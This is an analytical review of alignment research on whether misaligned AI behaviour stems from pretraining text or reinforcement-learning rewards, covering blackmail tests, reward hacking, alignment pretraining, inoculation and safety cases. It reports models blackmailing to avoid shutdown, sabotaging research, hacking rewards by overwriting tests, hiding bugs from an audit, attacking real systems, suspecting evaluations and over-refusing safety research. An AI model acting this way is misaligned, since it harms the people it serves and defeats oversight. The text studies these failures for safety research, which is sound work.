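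But behaviour learned from text may not be so open, since fiction is full of spies and traitors who behave impeccably until the right moment. Rare misbehaviour is also harder to find. In one exercise, Anthropic trained a model to put bugs in code only after it had worked through several sessions with the same memory file, and the company's alignment audit missed the behaviour.

A model can also cause serious harm without having a coherent goal. In its later assessment of four cybersecurity incidents, Anthropic describes how Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package in a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. The model pursued only its assigned exercise. Anthropic says the incidents changed its view of how severe the consequences of known failures can be. Its April argument applied only to the capability levels of the time.

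If the argument is roughly right, a data-level measure could prevent many visible failures and still leave most of the danger. Comparing the number of failures before and after the measure would then overstate how much risk it removed.

### Checking the training tasks for power-seeking incentives

Anthropic also looked for rewards that might teach a model to seek power. It gave an early version of Mythos Preview information about how each reinforcement learning environment worked and asked for a score out of 100, based on two criteria:

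- whether the environment encourages the model to pursue goals that extend broadly into the real world, beyond the immediate task
- whether seeking power, resources or influence would help the model earn a high reward

The grader had instructions to judge whether the strategies that earned reward would be worrying if the model used them after release, and not to dismiss an environment because it was only a simulation.

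No environment scored above 18. Staff reviewed every environment that scored above 5, as well as the 0.3 per cent that the grader repeatedly failed to assess, and found nothing concerning.

This is fair evidence that the training tasks didn't openly reward power-seeking, and it fits the earlier point that most tasks are short and self-contained. It is much weaker evidence against proxy misalignment, which comes from examples that look harmless individually, because the grader scored environments one at a time. A thousand environments that each slightly favour gathering more access could all score below 5 and together still teach the model to seek access.

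A low score would be stronger evidence if the same grader had given a high score to an environment built to reward power-seeking, but the published appendix describes no such test. Anthropic did run this kind of test on its monitoring of reinforcement learning, though a revised version of the update explains that it tested only one key component of the monitoring. That component caught about 90 per cent of the reward hacks Anthropic tried. The hacks it missed included a wrong answer stated so confidently that the grader accepted it.

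### Blackmail by Claude Opus 4

The best-known failure that Anthropic attributes to pretraining comes from a staged test. A model working as a company's email agent learns that an executive is about to shut it down, and finds emails showing that he is having an affair. In Anthropic's 2025 study of sixteen models, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96 per cent of runs. According to The Next Web (2026), the rates were 80 per cent for GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta and 79 per cent for DeepSeek-R1. These similar rates suggest a common cause, which could be either the similar internet text the companies train on or their similar training methods.

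Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026), in *Teaching Claude Why*, considered three explanations for the Claude models' behaviour:

- The training meant to make Claude helpful, honest and harmless had accidentally encouraged it.
- Claude had generalised badly from other training, such as the training meant to make it more capable.
- The safety training had a gap, and in unfamiliar situations Claude fell back on its pretraining prior.

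They now think the blackmail was largely due to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of ordinary chats without tools, whereas the blackmail test gives the model control of an email account. They think Claude treats the test as the start of a dramatic story and does what it expects an AI in such a story to do.

One piece of evidence comes from a related test in which the model can sabotage cancer research. Claude Sonnet 4 behaved much worse in this test when the prompt gave the AI a randomly chosen name other than Claude. It still misbehaved fairly often as Claude, but the difference suggests that its safety training was partly tied to the Claude character.

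They then trained a base model on 14 million tokens of fictional stories about AIs that follow Claude's constitution, Anthropic's description of how it wants Claude to behave. The stories didn't mention blackmail or resemble the tests, but the model misbehaved significantly less than one trained without them. With a much larger set of documents, including many stories, the blackmail rate fell from 65 to 19 per cent.

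Kutasov and colleagues also ran reinforcement learning on several versions of a smaller Claude model. Misalignment fell as training went on, even in the version trained without the special documents, and the improvement from the documents lasted through this training. They conclude that neither the safety training nor the capability training caused the blackmail.

### Whether rewards could still be the cause

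The fall in the blackmail rate during reinforcement learning supports a narrower conclusion than Anthropic draws. Anthropic used only environments that target harmlessness, which it chose as the most likely to reduce misalignment. The result is decent evidence that this kind of safety training doesn't teach blackmail. It provides little evidence about what happens when a model spends weeks learning to finish coding tasks, which is where we would expect to find the cause if rewards taught the behavior. To test that, Anthropic would have to repeat the run with capability-focused environments and see whether the blackmail rate rose.

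The effect of changing the model's name is also ambiguous. If safety training applies mainly to a character called Claude, using another name could make that training less effective. The behavior that then appears might come from science fiction villains in the pretraining data or from a habit learned through rewards.

The forum post *Anthropic's focus on hyperstition* makes a similar objection to the story experiments. "Hyperstition" here is the idea that writing about misaligned AI helps to bring it about. The post gives two other explanations that fit the data. The model might have copied stories about humans blackmailing each other, casting itself as the disgruntled employee in a contrived scenario full of hints that blackmail was the next step. Or reinforcement learning might have given it a weak drive for power, which the positive stories then overwhelmed. In either case, the success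 of the positive stories wouldn't show that stories about misaligned AI had caused the blackmail.

The study's starting models provide better evidence against a reward-driven cause than the three results that Kutasov and colleagues emphasise. These models had gone through only pretraining and supervised fine-tuning on generic transcripts, yet they misbehaved in more than 60 per cent of runs on the blackmail tests. They had not yet had any reinforcement learning of their own, so a drive acquired during it can't explain the behaviour. The transcripts did come from a production reinforcement learning run, so the models could in principle have picked up habits that were learned from rewards. But the transcripts were mostly harmless chats and tasks, which makes them an unlikely source of blackmail.

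Pretraining, combined with a gap in safety training, is the best available explanation for the blackmail. Reinforcement learning wasn't necessary, though it may have raised the rate in Opus 4. Later training evidently didn't overwrite what pretraining had taught. This is a serious problem for the strong version of the case against data-level work, which holds that later training overwrites whatever a model picked up from text.

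The evidence that stories about evil AI, rather than other text, caused the failure is much weaker. The distinction matters for filtering. A developer could remove much of the science fiction about murderous computers, but stories about human blackmail appear throughout novels, court reports and the news. If the model learned what to do from those, filtering out AI villains might change little, while adding stories about decent AIs could still help.

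A failure caused by pretraining isn't necessarily best fixed in pretraining. Kutasov and colleagues also fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on 3 million tokens of chats in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives thoughtful advice. This reduced misalignment about as much as training on 85 million tokens of examples modelled on the tests. However, they don't expect their methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack in environments that encourage it.

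### Selecting a character learned from text

This diagnosis rests on the theory that post-training selects and refines a character the model has already learned. Alex Turner's self-fulfilling misalignment hypothesis, set out in *Self-fulfilling misalignment data might be poisoning our AI models* (2025, posted as TurnTrout), applies this theory to writing about badly behaved AI. Turner has also described the problem as still "pretty hypothetical", according to Transformer's *Why AI reading science fiction could be a problem*.

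*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives a more general account, in which a model learns during pretraining to simulate many characters, including real people, fictional ones and AI systems. Post-training then shapes one of them, the Assistant, whose traits largely determine how the finished model behaves. On this view, each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is.

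In its strictest form, the theory treats fine-tuning as something like Bayesian updating. For two possible characters, one ruthless and one decent,

odds after training = odds before training × P(examples | ruthless) / P(examples | decent)

where the odds compare the ruthless character with the decent one. Suppose the ruthless character is polite in chat and turns nasty only when someone threatens to shut it down. Both characters would then write the same chat answers. The ratio is 1, and no amount of chat training changes the odds. But if the ruthless character passed up blackmail only half the time, ten independent examples of an agent passing it up would multiply its odds by (1/2)¹⁰, or about one in a thousand. Adding documents before post-training changes the starting odds.

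This explains why chat-based safety training could fail for an agent, but it fits the results of real training less well. When Kutasov and colleagues fine-tuned Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 transcripts in which the assistant passed up a chance to misbehave, its misalignment rate on similar tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. The rate fell to about 3 per cent when the transcripts also tended to show the assistant reasoning about its values. Perhaps an assistant that merely ignores an opportunity reveals little about its character. Even so, if the strict form were right, 10,000 examples should have reduced misalignment more. Marks and colleagues themselves consider the strict form somewhat too strong.

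The theory's best evidence is behaviour that no reward would plausibly have encouraged. When researchers started Claude Opus 4's reasoning with a phrase about not revealing its secret goal, the model said the goal was making paperclips, a common example in writing about AI takeover. Interpretability research, which studies a model's internal activity, also supports the theory. In GPT-4o, researchers found a feature that strongly controls emergent misalignment and responds to quotations from morally questionable characters in ordinary text. However, Marks and colleagues caution that features carried over from pretraining may be easier to find than new ones.

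The persona account and the reward-driven account predict different failures. If the model is playing a character, its misbehaviour should resemble something a person or a fictional AI would do, change with the name and the framing of the scene, and decline as safety training covers more situations. If rewards are responsible, misbehaviour should follow the flaws in the grading, even where no recognisable character would act that way. It should increase as training reinforces it and appear most readily in situations like the tasks where it earned reward. The blackmail fits the persona account on most of these points, while overwriting a test file to pass the test fits the reward-driven one.

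Both accounts can also be true of the same model, as when rewarding a fault leads to emergent misalignment. Marks and colleagues describe another such case, in which a model rewarded for keeping users engaged learns to switch between characters until it finds one that a user likes. The model would then be pursuing engagement even though none of its characters wanted it, and training on better documents about AI wouldn't remove the incentive.

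Marks and colleagues are unsure how complete their theory is. Neural networks can learn to play Go at a superhuman level by reinforcement learning alone, without human characters to draw on, so goal-directed behaviour doesn't have to come from text. They expect much larger amounts of post-training to create more opportunities for it to arise from reinforcement learning instead. But they hadn't noticed the theory becoming less useful during 2025, when post-training grew substantially.

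### A procedure for finding the cause

A developer first needs to measure the failure reliably, because one transcript can be misleading. In one of the cybersecurity incidents, an internal Anthropic model realised that it was attacking real systems and stopped. When Anthropic reran the model from earlier points in the transcript, it continued the attack in most runs.

The model's own explanation also isn't enough to trace a failure to pretraining or reinforcement learning. In July 2026, Anthropic said Claude had apparently attacked real targets because it believed they were simulated, but Anthropic later regretted making this claim so strongly. When researchers edited Mythos 5's transcript to make it clearer that the internet was real, the model kept attacking, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous.

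Models may also behave differently if they suspect a test. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) found that Gemini 3.1 Pro covertly sabotaged a simulated research project in 11 of 20 runs, and said in 12 runs that it might be in an evaluation. Sabotage was only slightly more common in those 12 runs than in the other eight, and the sample was too small to show whether suspicion affected the model's behavior. The researchers had also adjusted the scenario while testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro, so differences between models are poor evidence about how each developer's training went wrong.

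With a test that gives a stable rate, the developer can try four comparisons.

One way to trace a failure is to run the same test on checkpoints from after pretraining, after supervised fine-tuning and at several points during reinforcement learning. Rewards probably created the failure if it is absent before reinforcement learning and becomes more common as reward rises, but probably didn't if it is already common beforehand and doesn't increase.

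An early checkpoint can show no misaligned behavior simply because it lacks the skill to carry it out. A base model that can't operate an email account won't send a blackmail threat, whatever character it is playing, so the developer should also record what the model tries or plans to do. A checkpoint saved before a model's own reinforcement learning may still be influenced by the reinforcement learning of earlier models. Mythos Preview, for example, began post-training by imitating the reasoning of earlier Claude models, which had been through reinforcement learning.

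Even if a failure doesn't become more common during reinforcement learning, some environments may be encouraging it while others discourage it. Anthropic searched its training data for the origin of Mythos 5's biased reasoning, its tendency to interpret evidence in whatever way let it continue. It found examples in reinforcement learning transcripts, but they didn't become more common during training, which suggests that the environments don't directly encourage the habit. However, adding more alignment environments reduced it, so opposing effects could have kept the rate flat. Anthropic found no definitive root cause.

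To test whether suspect environments contributed to a failure, researchers can train two copies of the model from the same checkpoint, one with those environments and one without. If the failure disappears in the copy trained without them, they contributed to it. Replacing the environments with repaired versions is a better test, because removing them also removes practice and could make the model less capable of the bad behaviour.

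If the failure remains after an environment is removed, the cause could be pretraining or another environment with the same flaw. Removing one environment at a time can also miss a problem that comes from the mixture. Anthropic once found Claude refusing too many requests for help with AI safety research. It traced the refusals to an imbalance between datasets about safe behaviour in agents, which had taught the model to refuse prompts with certain stylistic features. Correcting the balance fixed the problem without any training on AI safety research.

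One test is to vary the AI's name, maker or described personality while keeping the situation the same. A large change in behaviour suggests that the model's idea of its character affects what it does. If the model exploits the same grading flaw under every name, a habit learned from rewards becomes a more likely explanation.

Names bring their own associations, so the developer should try several. As the Claude experiment shows, a new name can also weaken safety training without revealing where the underlying behaviour came from. This comparison needs no retraining, but it is better at showing when a failure appears than why the model learned it.

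A developer can train copies of the base model on different documents, then give them identical post-training. If removing a group of documents reduces the failure, those documents probably contributed to it. Adding good documents is easier and shows whether the prior can influence the behaviour, but it doesn't prove that pretraining caused the failure, because the additions might be overpowering a cause that lies elsewhere. Training one copy on the same amount of unrelated text controls for any effect of the extra training itself. A null result is hard to interpret because the developer may have added too few documents or removed the wrong ones.

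The most informative design varies both the documents and the rewards, which takes four models. The failure rates below are invented to show how the results might look.

| | Original documents | Improved documents |
|---|---|---|
| Flawed rewards | 40% | 10% |
| Repaired rewards | 5% | 5% |

Improving the documents alone lowers the failure rate from 40 per cent to 10 per cent, and repairing the rewards alone lowers it to 5 per cent. These reductions of 30 and 35 percentage points add up to more than 40 because most of the failures needed both causes. Better documents would therefore prevent three-quarters of the failures and better rewards seven-eighths, but these fractions can't be used to divide the failures between the two causes. The 10 per cent that remains with improved documents and flawed rewards could also grow with longer reinforcement learning, so the developer should test all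 four models at several points in training.

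## Testing whether documents about well-behaved AI survive reinforcement learning

Training a model on documents about well-behaved AI can improve its behaviour, but the reinforcement learning that follows could undo the improvement. OpenAI found that the benefit had disappeared from realistic agent tests by the end of training, while Anthropic found that it lasted. The two companies used different kinds of reinforcement learning, and two earlier experiments help explain why that could matter.

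### Documents that say Claude cheats

The AI Futures Project cites an Anthropic study by Hu, Wright and colleagues, *Training on Documents About Reward Hacking Induces Reward Hacking*, which compared documents about a Claude that always hacks its rewards with documents about one that never does. Neither set demonstrated hacking, so a model couldn't copy a technique from either.

The researchers trained several pretrained models on each set, then gave them tasks that tempted them to cheat, such as writing a glowing review of a phone with reported faults. In the largest model of an internal series, the documents about a cheating Claude raised the rate of cheating from 4.7 to 9.1 per cent, and the documents about an honest Claude lowered it to 3.5 per cent. In a Haiku model, one of Anthropic's smaller models, the first set raised the rate from 4.1 to 7.2 per cent and the second lowered it to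 2.9 per cent.

Hu and colleagues then gave the Haiku models realistic post-training. The worst behaviour, overwriting the function that tests the model's code, fell to about zero. The benefit of the honest documents survived reinforcement learning for helpfulness and harmlessness, but not supervised fine-tuning. They suggest that supervised fine-tuning changes more because it trains the model on answers written elsewhere, while reinforcement learning works with answers the model already gives. They tested the two methods separately, and a developer who used both in sequence would probably lose more of the effect.

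A small additional experiment tested reward hacking more directly. The researchers put models through supervised fine-tuning and then reinforcement learning with a grader that accepted hacks as well as proper solutions. All the models hacked more afterwards. Those trained on documents about a cheating Claude also reasoned about reward much more often than the others, even though fine-tuning had almost eliminated such reasoning. So documents can affect what a model learns from later rewards even after their visible effect has almost disappeared. The environment was a version of the researchers' own hacking test, so the result is only weak evidence of what would happen on a wide range of tasks.

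### Changing the pretraining text

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch and varied only the text about AI. Pretraining used 500 billion tokens per model, and midtraining used 50 billion. In the conditions with added documents, they made up about 1 per cent of the text.

The test had 4,174 short scenarios, each offering a choice between one aligned and one misaligned action. The researchers had generated documents to match about two-thirds of the scenarios and held out the rest. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action before post-training.

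| Training text | Scenarios with matching documents | Held-back scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 45% | 40% |
| Most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about misaligned AI | 51% | 40% |
| Unfiltered, plus documents about aligned AI | 9% | 6% |

Each matched scenario had about 2,800 documents showing an AI making the right choice in a similar situation, so the 9 per cent figure could partly reflect familiarity. The improvement was equally large on the held-back scenarios, which makes that less likely. But in both sets the model picks between two written options about AI safety, which is much easier than behaving well through a long task.

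Tice and colleagues then gave every model the same supervised fine-tuning and preference training, which teaches a model to favour the better of two answers. With a prompt telling the model to be helpful, honest and harmless, the unfiltered model chose the misaligned action 34 per cent of the time, and the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI did so 9 per cent of the time. The gap was 25 percentage points, down from 36 in the base models. Surprisingly, the model trained on extra documents about misaligned AI also behaved better than the unfiltered one. This is some evidence against the idea that models simply adopt the behaviour described in their training data.

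The timing of the documents made little difference to misalignment in the post-trained models. The misalignment rate was 13.2 per cent when the documents were added throughout training and 15.2 per cent when they were added only in the last 1 per cent of base-model training. A developer could therefore try the method on an existing base model. Adding the documents lowered average scores on seven ability tests by 2 to 4 percentage points.

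The study did not use reinforcement learning. It did fine-tune the models on harmful advice, and the documents about well-behaved AI failed to prevent emergent misalignment. Training on those documents evidently gave little protection against later training that contradicted them.

### OpenAI's test with capability training

In *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?*, published in March 2026, OpenAI tried to repeat the result on a stronger model. It made three versions of a pretrained model about the size of its o4-mini. One was trained on 230,000 of Tice and colleagues' documents about aligned AI (about 340 million tokens), another was trained on the same number of documents about misaligned AI, and the third skipped this stage.

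All three then went through supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on maths, coding and reasoning questions with checkable answers. OpenAI left out safety training because it could have hidden or exaggerated the effect of the documents.

On Tice and colleagues' multiple-choice questions, the model trained on documents about well-behaved AI still scored best and the one trained on documents about badly behaved AI scored worst, as expected, but the differences were smaller than in the original study. In chat tests, these two models mostly scored similarly, and both did at least as well as the model trained on neither set of documents.

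The agent tests included scenarios from Apollo Research in which a model could secretly break rules. They also included coding tasks with impossible requirements, such as a running time no program could achieve, so a model that passed must have cheated. The three models' average scores across the agent tests did not differ significantly. The model trained on good documents did best on tests of colluding with another agent and falsifying logs, but worst on a test that involved checking a long document.

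Reinforcement learning didn't make the models behave worse in general. Scores on every chat test except blackmail improved during training, so the result doesn't look like a gradual loss of good character. More likely, the documents' benefit never extended far beyond the kind of scenario they contain, or reinforcement learning brought the other models up to the same level.

OpenAI was also surprised that documents about misaligned AI sometimes helped more than documents about aligned AI. OpenAI suggests that both kinds make alignment failures more salient to the model, so it learns good behaviour more easily from reinforcement learning. If so, some of the benefit comes from the subject of the documents, regardless of how the AI in them behaves. But OpenAI trained only one model per condition, and small differences between single runs could easily be due to chance.

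### Anthropic's test with harmlessness training

Kutasov and colleagues found that their documents and stories reduced blackmail from 65 to 19 per cent. They measured this after only a little supervised fine-tuning, so the result doesn't show how much of the reduction would survive reinforcement learning.

Their separate run of harmlessness training compared four versions of a Haiku-class model:

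- One had only generic supervised fine-tuning, mostly on harmless chats, maths and coding.
- One read documents about the constitution first, then had the same fine-tuning.
- One read the documents, then trained on good examples of harmless behaviour.
- One read the documents, then trained on answers to questions about its own values.

Throughout reinforcement learning, the versions trained on the documents kept their lead on staged agent tests, questions about the constitution and an automated audit. This is good evidence that the benefits of document training and harmlessness training can add up.

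Other results in the study suggest that the documents didn't fully change the model's view of itself, and that a model can learn a lot about a character called Claude without always acting as that character. Models gave different answers when asked what Claude believes and what they themselves believe, and the gap was still there in Claude Opus 4.5.

### Why the two companies got different results

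| | OpenAI | Anthropic's persistence test |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Scenarios in which various AIs choose well or badly | Documents about the constitution Claude should follow |
| Model | Similar in size to o4-mini | Haiku-class |
| Reinforcement learning | Maths, coding and reasoning | Harmlessness |
| Tests | Multiple choice, chat, and agent tasks including impossible coding problems | Blackmail and similar staged scenarios, questions about the constitution, automated audit |
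| After reinforcement learning | No average difference in agent tests | Models with documents kept their lead |

The kind of reinforcement learning is probably the most important difference. Harmlessness training rewards the behaviour that the constitution describes, so it reinforces what the model learned from the documents. Capability training doesn't specifically reinforce that learning, because it rewards correct answers regardless of the model's character.

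Some of the disagreement also comes from differences in the tests. Both companies tested blackmail and got largely similar results. On OpenAI's blackmail test after capability training, the model trained on good documents behaved better than the one trained on bad documents, and both did better than the model trained on none. Anthropic's experiment didn't include impossible coding problems, where a model is tempted to cheat to finish its task. The documents might therefore have helped with dramatic moral choices at both companies without reducing cheating at either.

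Anthropic's documents may also have been better suited to this purpose because they describe the character that the model will actually play. *Teaching Claude Why* found that training on the reasons for good behaviour helped more than training on the behaviour alone. *Model Spec Midtraining* (Li, Wichers and colleagues, 2026) showed that such documents can change what a model learns later. Two models with identical alignment fine-tuning adopted different values depending on which specification their earlier training documents described.

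The models differed as well, but there is little evidence on how much that mattered.

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) compares later training methods in a more controlled way. It uses an invented world where an AI assigns crews to trading voyages. Some models read documents about dispatchers who follow a charter of fairness rules, and others read about dispatchers who always pick the cheapest crew. The researchers then trained the models on voyages where both approaches lead to the same choice and tested them on voyages where the approaches conflict.

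After supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on the charter documents followed the charter 90 per cent of the time. Changing 164 of the 8,192 fine-tuning examples (2 per cent) to favour the cheapest crew reduced that to 13 per cent, even though the model had been midtrained on 190 million tokens.

They also compared supervised fine-tuning with reinforcement learning on a version of Gemma 4, an open model from Google. The charter documents raised charter-following by 34 percentage points with supervised fine-tuning but by only 8 with reinforcement learning when the model answered without reasoning first. After that reinforcement learning, the models chose the cheapest crew slightly more often than not, whatever documents they had read.

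This result is awkward for alignment pretraining. The reward never favoured price over the charter, so if a model's starting character decides between equally rewarded motives, as in the policy-gradient argument, the effect should have been larger. But the motives may not have been equally rewarded in practice. Comparing prices is easier than applying seven rules in order, so a model that went by price would probably make fewer mistakes and score higher. Many shortcuts in real tasks have the same advantage over careful work.

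Baines and colleagues also found that chat tests did not detect the change. The model that had switched to choosing the cheapest crew still described and endorsed the charter about as often as the model that followed it. When models reasoned before answering, some quoted phrases from the charter but still chose the cheapest crew. OpenAI's agent tests are therefore more informative about lasting behaviour than either company's questions about values.

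### When the rewards favour cheating

Tests that use harmlessness training or ordinary capability training don't cover the hardest case, in which the reward favours the behaviour the documents discourage. Kutasov and colleagues "do not claim (or believe)" that their methods would reduce reward hacking in that case.

Khursheed, Morris and Roger (2026), in *It's Just a Small Weapon*, tested this case on GPT-OSS 20B. They wrote constitutions with five rules, including one against gaming evaluations. They taught the model these rules with synthetic documents, then supervised fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning in which another model graded its answers against the constitution. They then trained it in some of the flawed coding environments that Yudelson and Ivanov built.

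The original model's hacking rate on one set of impossible coding problems rose from 3 to 38 per cent. The models trained on a constitution also learned to hack. About a quarter of each training step rewarded them for good answers to questions about the constitution, but this didn't reduce the hacking. Some of the questions were about gaming a metric, but what the models learned from them in conversation didn't carry over to coding.

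Some of the training's effect did last in other settings. On writing tasks, such as a thank-you note scored by how many grateful phrases it contains, the models with a constitution hacked about half as often as the original model, even after learning to hack code. The researchers suggest that this may explain Anthropic's result, because harmlessness training never rewarded the opposite of what the documents taught.

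Another experiment rewarded the models for answering harmful requests rewritten as maths problems. After 60 training steps, the original model gave harmful answers to 82 per cent of these requests and the constitution models to 60 per cent. By 120 steps, the two rates were about the same, as expected from the worked example of reward hacking. A version trained without the rule against harm was just as slow to change, so the delay didn't come from that rule in particular.

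The constitution models' reasoning also included arguments that their rules didn't apply. Such arguments preceded 92 per cent of their harmful answers, compared with 34 per cent of the original model's. One example was that a home-made blade was "just a small weapon". A monitor could look for these arguments. But after the models were trained in the flawed coding environments, monitors caught fewer of the constitution models' hacks on one set of software tasks, apparently because those models hacked on tasks where cheating was harder to spot.

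These results come from one fairly small model, and every training environment was hackable, which is harsher than a normal training run. The experiment also combined documents with two other kinds of training, so it can't measure the effect of documents alone. But if all three together didn't prevent hacking, documents alone would be unlikely to prevent it in the same environments.

### Stories about AIs that cheat and stay good

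If some reward hacking is inevitable, a developer could try to stop it from spreading into other bad behaviour. The forum post *Maybe we should pretrain on synthetic data about good-but-reward-hacking AIs* proposes doing this by pretraining on stories about AIs that exploit flaws in their training tasks but are otherwise trustworthy. It calls this idea inoculation pretraining, which is related to inoculation prompting.

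The proposal relies on the persona selection model's idea of training as evidence about character. Suppose that, after learning to be helpful, a model gives a 1 per cent chance to being an evil AI and 0.1 per cent to being a good AI that hacks. The rest goes to being a good AI that never hacks. If the model then finds itself hacking, it can rule out the last possibility. If the other two characters are equally likely to hack, the chance of being evil becomes

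1 / (1 + 0.1) ≈ 91%

If stories had raised the starting chance of being a good AI that hacks to 10 per cent, the same hack would leave only

1 / (1 + 10) ≈ 9%

These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why stories about honest AIs might fail where stories about AIs that cheat but are otherwise good would succeed. When the model has just cheated, the honest stories give it no example of a good character that did the same.

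The post acknowledges that such stories could make a model hack sooner and more often, including after release. It proposes them as a fallback, while developers would still train against hacking. A commenter worries that such an AI might be more likely to become a schemer than one trained to resist hacking.

Jose and Stastny (2026), in *Shallow Beliefs*, ran a close version of this test. They trained Llama 3.3 70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents explaining that reward hacking is compatible with good behaviour because it helps developers find and fix flaws. Then they rewarded the model on 103 coding problems with incorrect tests, which it could pass only by hacking. As controls, they used a version of the environment with the loopholes closed, and models that had not been trained on the documents.

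After learning to hack, the model trained on the documents became more misaligned than models that hadn't been trained on them. Its overall misalignment scores ranged from 0.37 to 0.55 across four training runs, compared with 0.25 to 0.36 across five runs for the others. It also learned to hack faster. The documents had seemed to work at first, because the model defended reward hacking under direct questioning, in debates and when judging its own hacks. Inoculation prompting in the same environment kept misalignment close to the level of models that hadn't learned to hack.

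Jose and Stastny think the documents may have strengthened an existing link between hacking and bad character, even while arguing against it. In another test, they wrote documents that linked hacking to a style of ethical reasoning, a link the model didn't already have. Models that read these and then learned to hack adopted that style. Documents may therefore be better at creating associations than at breaking them.

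This result should make developers much less confident in inoculation pretraining, but it doesn't rule out the method. The researchers took a model that had already been through post-training and trained it on about 200 million more tokens, and many of the documents argued that hacking was acceptable in general. Training a model earlier on stories about a particular AI that cheats on flawed tests but is honest about everything else might have a different effect.

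O'Brien, Young and colleagues (2026), several of whom also worked on *Alignment Pretraining*, had more success with a narrower approach in *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms*. They invented a token for a "quarantine" mode and wrote documents in which AIs are allowed to misbehave in that mode for research purposes but remain good outside it. They then trained a 120-billion-parameter model on harmful advice with the token in the prompt, and tested it without the token.

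After supervised fine-tuning, a model trained on the documents gave misaligned answers 17 per cent of the time on a broad range of tests, compared with 41 per cent for a model that had the same prompts but was not trained on the documents. Inoculation prompting did about as well on those tests and better on harmful advice itself. When reinforcement learning rewarded harmful advice, the most varied set of documents kept misalignment near zero in every run, but inoculation prompting did not.

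But the method didn't work consistently on a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family, and 1.8 billion tokens of documents worked less well than 300 million. A prompt that mentioned "quarantine mode" without the special token raised broad misalignment from 17 to 37 per cent. The researchers also rewarded harmful advice instead of hacks, so the method still needs to be tested on flawed coding tasks.

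Researchers could test inoculation pretraining directly by training three copies of a base model on different text: stories about good AIs that hack, stories about good AIs that never hack, and unrelated text. They would then reward all three models for the same hacks and compare their behaviour in other situations once they hacked equally often. Comparing them after the same number of training steps would be misleading if one set of stories made hacking start sooner. The researchers should also check how often each model hacks ordinary tasks after training, because the method would only partly solve the problem if a model stayed honest in conversation but cheated on its users' tasks.

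### A decisive test

Jose and Stastny's design comes closest to what is needed, because they varied the documents and the rewards separately. Their documents defended hacking, though, and don't show what would happen to a model that had read about well-behaved AI. A decisive test would start from one base model and give separate copies the same number of tokens of different text:

- unrelated documents
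- scenarios like those OpenAI used
- constitution documents and stories like Anthropic's

Every copy would get the same brief supervised fine-tuning. The researchers would then train each kind of model in three separate ways: on coding tasks with reliable tests, on the same tasks with loopholes in some of them, and with Anthropic's kind of harmlessness training. Putting loopholes in only some tasks would be more realistic than making every task hackable, and would let the model earn most of its reward honestly.

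Each condition would need several runs, since hacking can become common early in one run and late in the next. With three runs per condition, an exact two-sided permutation test between two conditions can't give a p-value below 0.1, but with four it can reach about 0.03. Running all nine combinations four times would take 36 reinforcement learning runs. A team with less compute could drop OpenAI's scenarios and the harmlessness training, which would leave 16 runs.

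The main tests should be agent tasks that nobody used when writing the documents or choosing the training settings. They should include impossible coding problems, chances to take access that the task doesn't need, and staged conflicts such as the blackmail scenario. The researchers should run these tests before reinforcement learning and at several points during it, to distinguish a benefit that faded from one that never extended to agent tasks. The researchers should also measure how often each model identifies a task as a possible test, because OpenAI warns that documents about alignment might make models more aware of evaluations, which could look like better behaviour.

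If the benefit of Anthropic's documents lasted through the clean coding tasks and the benefit of OpenAI's did not, the choice of documents would explain much of the disagreement. If both sets lost their benefit on those tasks but kept it through harmlessness training, the rewards would explain it better. The tasks with loopholes would show whether documents can limit the damage from flawed rewards. Even if every model learned to hack, those trained on good documents might still refuse to blackmail anyone or take extra access. A developer could then justify using the documents to contain the effects of reward hacking, but would still have to fix the tasks to prevent the hacking itself.

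## Judging a safety case that rests on what a model cannot do

A developer who can't show that a model will behave well can argue instead that it couldn't do serious harm if it tried. Filtering training data supports this inability argument because it produces a model that fails tests of weapons knowledge. The argument works fairly well for weapons misuse. Developers also use versions of it for misalignment, where it is harder to defend and can stop being true with the next model.

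### Four kinds of safety argument

Clymer, Gabrieli and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Cases*, sort the arguments that a developer could put in a safety case into four kinds. They compare an AI system to a robber who might steal a diamond:

- Inability: the robber is an infant who can't walk yet.
- Control: the robber could steal the diamond but is in jail.
- Trustworthiness: the robber is free and able to steal it, but is firmly committed to obeying the law.
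- Deference: the manager of a security firm, whose judgement the owner has good reason to trust, says the diamond is safe. For AI, the manager would be another AI system.

Clymer and colleagues rate each argument on how soon a developer could use it, how much confidence it could give, and how well it would hold up for very powerful systems. Tests for dangerous capabilities, the main evidence for inability, do well on the first two. A company can build them without a research breakthrough, and if a model is far too weak to be dangerous, the developer needs no other argument. The tests do badly on the third because the researchers expect that a system able to automate half of all cognitive work, weighted by economic value, would already have some of the dangerous abilities.

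Inability is the easiest of the four to argue because the developer needs only a low test score and good reasons to believe it. For control, the developer has to show that monitors and restrictions work against a model that is trying to get round them. For trustworthiness, they have to predict behaviour in situations nobody tested, and for deference, they first need an AI adviser they can trust. Clymer and colleagues therefore expect developers to start with inability and move through the other kinds of argument as models improve.

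### An inability argument for a filtered model

Suppose a developer has filtered knowledge of biological weapons out of the pretraining data and keeps the model's weights private. Following the structure that Clymer and colleagues set out, the argument could go like this:

1. The threat is an untrained person who uses the model to make a biological weapon.
2. To help enough, the model would need to be able to do certain safer tasks, such as answering expert questions about pathogens and finding errors in laboratory protocols.
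3. The model fails these tasks, even with the search tools it will have in deployment.
4. It still fails after the developer fine-tunes it to do them.
5. The fine-tuning would have brought out the ability if the model had it.
6. The model will not gain the ability while it is in use.
7. The developer's testers are about as good as real attackers at finding ways to use the model.
8. Therefore, the model can't give an untrained person enough help to make a biological weapon.

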